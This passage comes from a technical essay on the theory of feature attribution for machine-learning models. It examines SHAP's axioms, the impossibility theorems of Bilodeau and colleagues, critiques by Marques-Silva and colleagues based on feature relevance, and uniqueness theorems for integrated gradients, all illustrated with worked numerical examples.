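This intuition conflicts with the axioms. Suppose a filter computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-1)$, which detects a bright pixel next to a dark one. Both pixels have brightness 3, and an absent pixel has brightness 0. The first pixel alone gives an output of 2, the second alone gives 0, and both together give 0. The Shapley values are 1 and −1.

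Giving both pixels zero in the silent filter would satisfy local accuracy, because the total is 0. But consider another model that outputs 2 if at least one pixel is present. The pixels are interchangeable in that model, so by symmetry each gets 1. The first pixel adds 2 on its own and nothing when the second is already present, as it does in the silent filter, so by consistency it must get 1 in the filter too. A method that gives both pixels zero in the filter therefore has to give up consistency or symmetry.

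Another reviewer thought local accuracy seemed too restrictive, and also proposed a sanity check. If a model is already a simple sum of 0/1 features, its explanation should be the model itself, but SHAP doesn't return it. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the attributions as

$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-E[x_j]),$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight and $E[x_j]$ is its average. If fever adds 5 to a score and half of all patients have one, a patient with a fever gets 2.5 for it and a patient without one gets −2.5. The reviewer expected 5 and 0.

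Both answers satisfy all the properties. They differ only in whether an absent feature takes its average value or zero. However, the printed formula for linear models violates local accuracy because Lundberg and Lee set the constant to the model's intercept, which is 0 here. The explanation for the patient with a fever therefore adds up to 2.5 instead of 5. The constant should be the average output, 2.5.

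### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

People often use attributions to predict how a model's output would change if a feature changed. If income has a large positive attribution in a loan decision, an applicant may conclude that earning a little more would improve their chances of approval. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that this inference can fail completely.

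The preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that attributions that are *complete* and *linear* can fail to do better than random guessing at revealing how a model behaves, if the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks. Completeness is another name for local accuracy, and linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sums of the models' attributions. The preprint names SHAP and integrated gradients as examples of methods with both properties.

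A model with one feature is enough to show why. Let $x$ be an applicant's income on some scale, with a baseline of 0, and compare two models:

| Model | $x=0$ | $x=0.75$ | $x=1$ | $x=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.75)$ | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 |

For an applicant at $x=1$, both outputs are 1 and both constants are 0, so local accuracy gives income an attribution of 1 in both models. But a small rise in income increases the first model's score and lowers the second's. Any rule that predicts the direction of this change from the attribution alone has the same input for both models, so if it is right 80% of the time for the first, it is right 20% of the time for the second.

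The example uses only local accuracy, so reweighting the feature orders wouldn't help. When there are more features, linearity lets us build the same bend into one part of a larger model.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their result to three uses of attributions: describing how a model responds to changes near the input, advising people how to get a different decision (*recourse*), and finding out whether a model relies on a *spurious* feature, such as a watermark that happens to appear in most training images of one class.

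A model can use a spurious feature even when that feature's Shapley value is zero. For example, the output of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 0.5 at $x=0.5$, then falls back to 0 at $x=1$. With a baseline of $x=0$, the feature gets no credit at $x=1$, just as it would in a model that ignores it. A non-zero Shapley value with a fixed baseline does prove that the model uses the feature.

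The theorem does not cover every case. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so dividing an attribution by the feature's distance from its baseline gives that slope, which tells us the effect of any further change. For a very small change in the input to any smooth model, the slope at that input is enough. For a particular larger change, we can run the model again. One extra run shows whether an income of 1.1 gives 1.1 or 0.8.

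The theorem also doesn't establish how common misleading attributions are. It shows that models with them exist in any rich enough class, but a trained loan model's output may rise steadily with income. The theorem isn't evidence against using attributions to divide the difference between an output and its baseline, either. In both rows of the table, income does account for a difference of 1.

### When an irrelevant feature gets the credit

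*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) began a separate line of criticism concerning the features that guarantee a prediction. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values keeps the prediction the same however the other features vary. A sufficient set is an *abductive explanation* if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

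Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, argue that irrelevant features should get no credit and relevant ones should get some. One of their classifiers takes three 0/1 features and outputs a class from 0 to 3. When $x_1=1$, it outputs class 1. When $x_1=0$ and $x_3=1$, it outputs class 3. When $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both 0, it outputs class 2 if $x_2=1$ and class 0 if $x_2=0$.

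For the input (1, 0, 0), knowing $x_1$ is enough to guarantee class 1, so $x_1$ is the only relevant feature. But if all inputs are equally likely, $x_1$ has the smallest Shapley value in absolute size, about −0.04, compared with about −0.17 for $x_2$ and −0.29 for $x_3$.

This example treats class labels as quantities. If the classes are types of flower, an average class of 1.5 means nothing. If we instead explain an output that is 1 for class 1 and 0 for any other class, $x_1$ gets 0.5 and the other features get 0, so the problem here comes from averaging the labels.

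Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, answer this objection with models whose outputs are real quantities. Their simplest example has two features, and *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* uses a version with these outputs:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). Knowing that $x_1=1$ is sufficient to determine that the output is 1, so $x_2$ adds no information. If we know only that $x_2=1$, the output could be either 1 or 1.5.

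With all four inputs equally likely, the average output is 0.75. It is 1 if we know $x_1$, 1.25 if we know $x_2$, and 1 if we know both. Learning $x_1$ first raises the average by 0.25, and learning it second lowers it by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. Learning $x_2$ first raises the average by 0.5, and learning it second changes nothing, so the irrelevant feature, $x_2$, gets all the credit, with a Shapley value of 0.25.

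This attribution satisfies all the properties. The credits sum to 0.25, the difference between the output and the average. The relevant feature gets zero credit because its two effects cancel, which can happen whenever we average positive and negative contributions.

Létoffé and colleagues find similar failures beyond small tables. These occur in continuous models, including some whose outputs can't change faster than a fixed rate, and in arbitrarily smooth models. They can also make the irrelevant feature's credit as large as they want by scaling up the example. They prove that classifiers with 0/1 features and outputs can fail this way too: for any number of features from four upwards, there is a case where an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score.

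### Is relevance the right standard?

Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge the obvious reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things and needn't agree. A simpler classifier, which flags any patient with a fever or a cough, supports this reply. For a patient with a fever but no cough, the fever guarantees the flag, so the lack of a cough is irrelevant. Yet if all combinations of the two symptoms are equally likely, the lack of a cough has a Shapley value of −0.125, while the fever's is 0.375.

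That −0.125 doesn't look like a mistake. Before we know about the fever, learning that the patient has no cough lowers the chance of a flag from 3/4 to 1/2. So the lack of a cough is evidence against a flag, though the fever outweighs it. A doctor could want to know both facts.

Huang and Marques-Silva defend their standard by connecting it to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed in a way that alters the prediction. They prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of changes that alters the prediction. This adds little independent support for their standard, because they allow changes of any size, which makes a minimal adversarial example almost the same thing as one of their explanations. The proof shows what relevance means in practice, but it doesn't show that every explanation ought to measure relevance.

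For recourse, though, they have a strong case. Someone who relies on the Shapley values for the two-feature model would try changing $x_2$, which got all the credit, and the output would stay at 1. Changing $x_1$, which got no credit, would move the output to 1.5.

Relevance also has weaknesses. A feature is either relevant or not, so one that matters in one combination out of a million can be as relevant as one that matters in half of them. The definition includes combinations that could never occur. And when the outputs are real numbers, someone has to decide how large a change must be to count.

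In the two-feature example, which features are relevant depends on that threshold. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* treats outputs as the same if they differ by at most 0.5. Since 1 and 1.5 differ by exactly 0.5, knowing $x_2=1$ would then also guarantee the output, which would make $x_2$ relevant. The example works as intended only with a threshold below 0.5. With a threshold of 1.5 or more, all outputs count as the same and neither feature is relevant.

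### Changing the game instead of the formula

*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* keeps the Shapley formula and blames the set function. It proposes several replacements. One is the probability that the output stays the same when only the features in $S$ are known. Another is 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. With a threshold below 0.5, the two-feature example becomes:

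| Known features | Average output | Probability of the same output | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values ($x_1$, $x_2$) | 0, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | 1, 0 |

Both replacements give $x_2$ a score of zero. More generally, the version based on guarantees gives a feature a score of zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Learning another feature can never destroy a guarantee, so no marginal contribution is negative and the contributions cannot cancel.

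The version based on probabilities lacks this protection. When a classifier that outputs 0 or 1 predicts 1, the probability of the same output equals the average output, so the patient with a fever and no cough again gets 0.375 for fever and −0.125 for cough.

Probabilities are easier to use in practice, however, because existing SHAP software can compute the scores after a small change to the model it explains. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* tests this on six decision trees and 112 inputs. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one on 43 inputs, and the modified version never did. The trees came from earlier papers about SHAP's failures, so 43 out of 112 is not an estimate of how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

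For some logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values can be computed in a manageable amount of time, but computing the version based on guarantees is NP-hard. No known method computes that version quickly for all of these circuits.

The repair also changes the scores' total. In the version based on guarantees, unless the output is guaranteed from the start, the scores sum to 1 whether the model's output is 0.51 or 99. They no longer explain the size of the output, so local accuracy fails for the original model. They also can't be negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against a decision. The scores may be enough for a lender who wants to know which facts settled a decision, but a lender who wants to know how an applicant's risk reached 30% would learn very little from them.

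### Integrated gradients is unique too

SHAP is not the only attribution method with a uniqueness theorem, so having one does not show that a method is right. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, for example, prove several uniqueness theorems for integrated gradients.

Integrated gradients has a history similar to SHAP's. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced the method in 2017, claimed that it was the only method satisfying a form of symmetry among those that follow a path from the baseline to the input. Other researchers then found counterexamples. The symmetry condition applied only when two features had equal values and equal baselines, so a method could take the straight path in those cases and a different path in all others, and still satisfy the condition.

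One of the corrected theorems is close to Young's. It assumes completeness, linearity, zero credit for ignored features and *symmetric monotonicity*. Write $A_i(F)$ for the attribution of feature $i$ in model $F$, and $x'_i$ for its baseline value (here $x'$ is a real input, not a vector of zeros and ones). The condition is that

$$\text{if }\;\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\le\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_j}\;\text{ everywhere between } x' \text{ and } x,\quad\text{then }\;\frac{A_i(F)}{x_i-x'_i}\le\frac{A_j(G)}{x_j-x'_j}.$$

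Under this condition, if one model responds to feature $i$ no more strongly than another responds to feature $j$, then $i$ must get no more credit per unit of change than $j$. A feature that equals its baseline gets zero credit. For smooth models, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies all four conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the result to networks with ReLUs by adjusting this condition or adding another. The idea comes from cost sharing, where Young published a similar theorem in 1985, the same year as his theorem on the Shapley value.

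Two monotonicity theorems can select different methods because their conditions depend on different information about the model. Property 3 depends only on the model's outputs for the simplified inputs, which are the corners of a box with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite one. Symmetric monotonicity depends on the model's slopes everywhere inside that box.

The Shapley value with a fixed baseline also satisfies the slope condition when we compare the same feature in two models. A marginal contribution is the integral of the slope along one edge of the box, so if the slopes don't fall from one model to the other, neither do the contributions. But the contributions can stay the same even if some slopes fall, because a model can have steeper slopes in some places and shallower ones in others and still give the same outputs at the corners. This is how integrated gradients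 violates consistency on $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$.

The Shapley value violates symmetric monotonicity only in comparisons between different features. In the earlier example, $(x_1+x_2)^3$, the slope is always the same for both features. With a baseline of zero and an input of (5, 1), symmetric monotonicity therefore requires both features to get the same credit per unit of change from the baseline. Integrated gradients gives each feature 36 per unit, while the Shapley value gives 34 to $x_1$ and 46 to $x_2$.

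Symmetry again singles out one method, but in a different form. For the Shapley value, two features must get equal credit if they make equal marginal contributions, while for integrated gradients they must get equal credit per unit of change if the model responds equally to both. Without either requirement, many methods remain. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restate a theorem that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, zero credit for ignored features and a mild condition on positive credit are the averages over *monotone* paths, on which no feature ever moves back towards its baseline. Changing the features one at a time in a fixed order gives a path along the edges of the box between the baseline and the input. The Shapley value averages over all such paths, and integrated gradients uses the straight line from the baseline to the input.

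The Shapley value and integrated gradients divide a product term differently only if its features have different powers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use an extreme case to argue for integrated gradients. The model is $x_1^{100}x_2$, the input is (2, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0). The Shapley value gives each feature half of the output, a split they call naive. Integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the output to $x_1$ and 1/101 to $x_2$. This seems right if we care about adjusting the features, because raising $x_1$ by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while raising $x_2$ by 1% raises the output by only 1%. An equal split makes sense if we care about removing features instead, because removing either one reduces the output to zero.

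Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single attribution method is best. In cost sharing, no method can have every desirable property, and they think the same may be true of attribution. They suggest using the less common axioms to decide where a method is suitable. A pixel's brightness can take any value between the baseline and the input, so it can make sense to count the model's slopes there. But a feature that records whether an applicant has ever defaulted can only be 0 or 1, so a method that depends on the slopes in between relies on outputs for applicants who can't exist.
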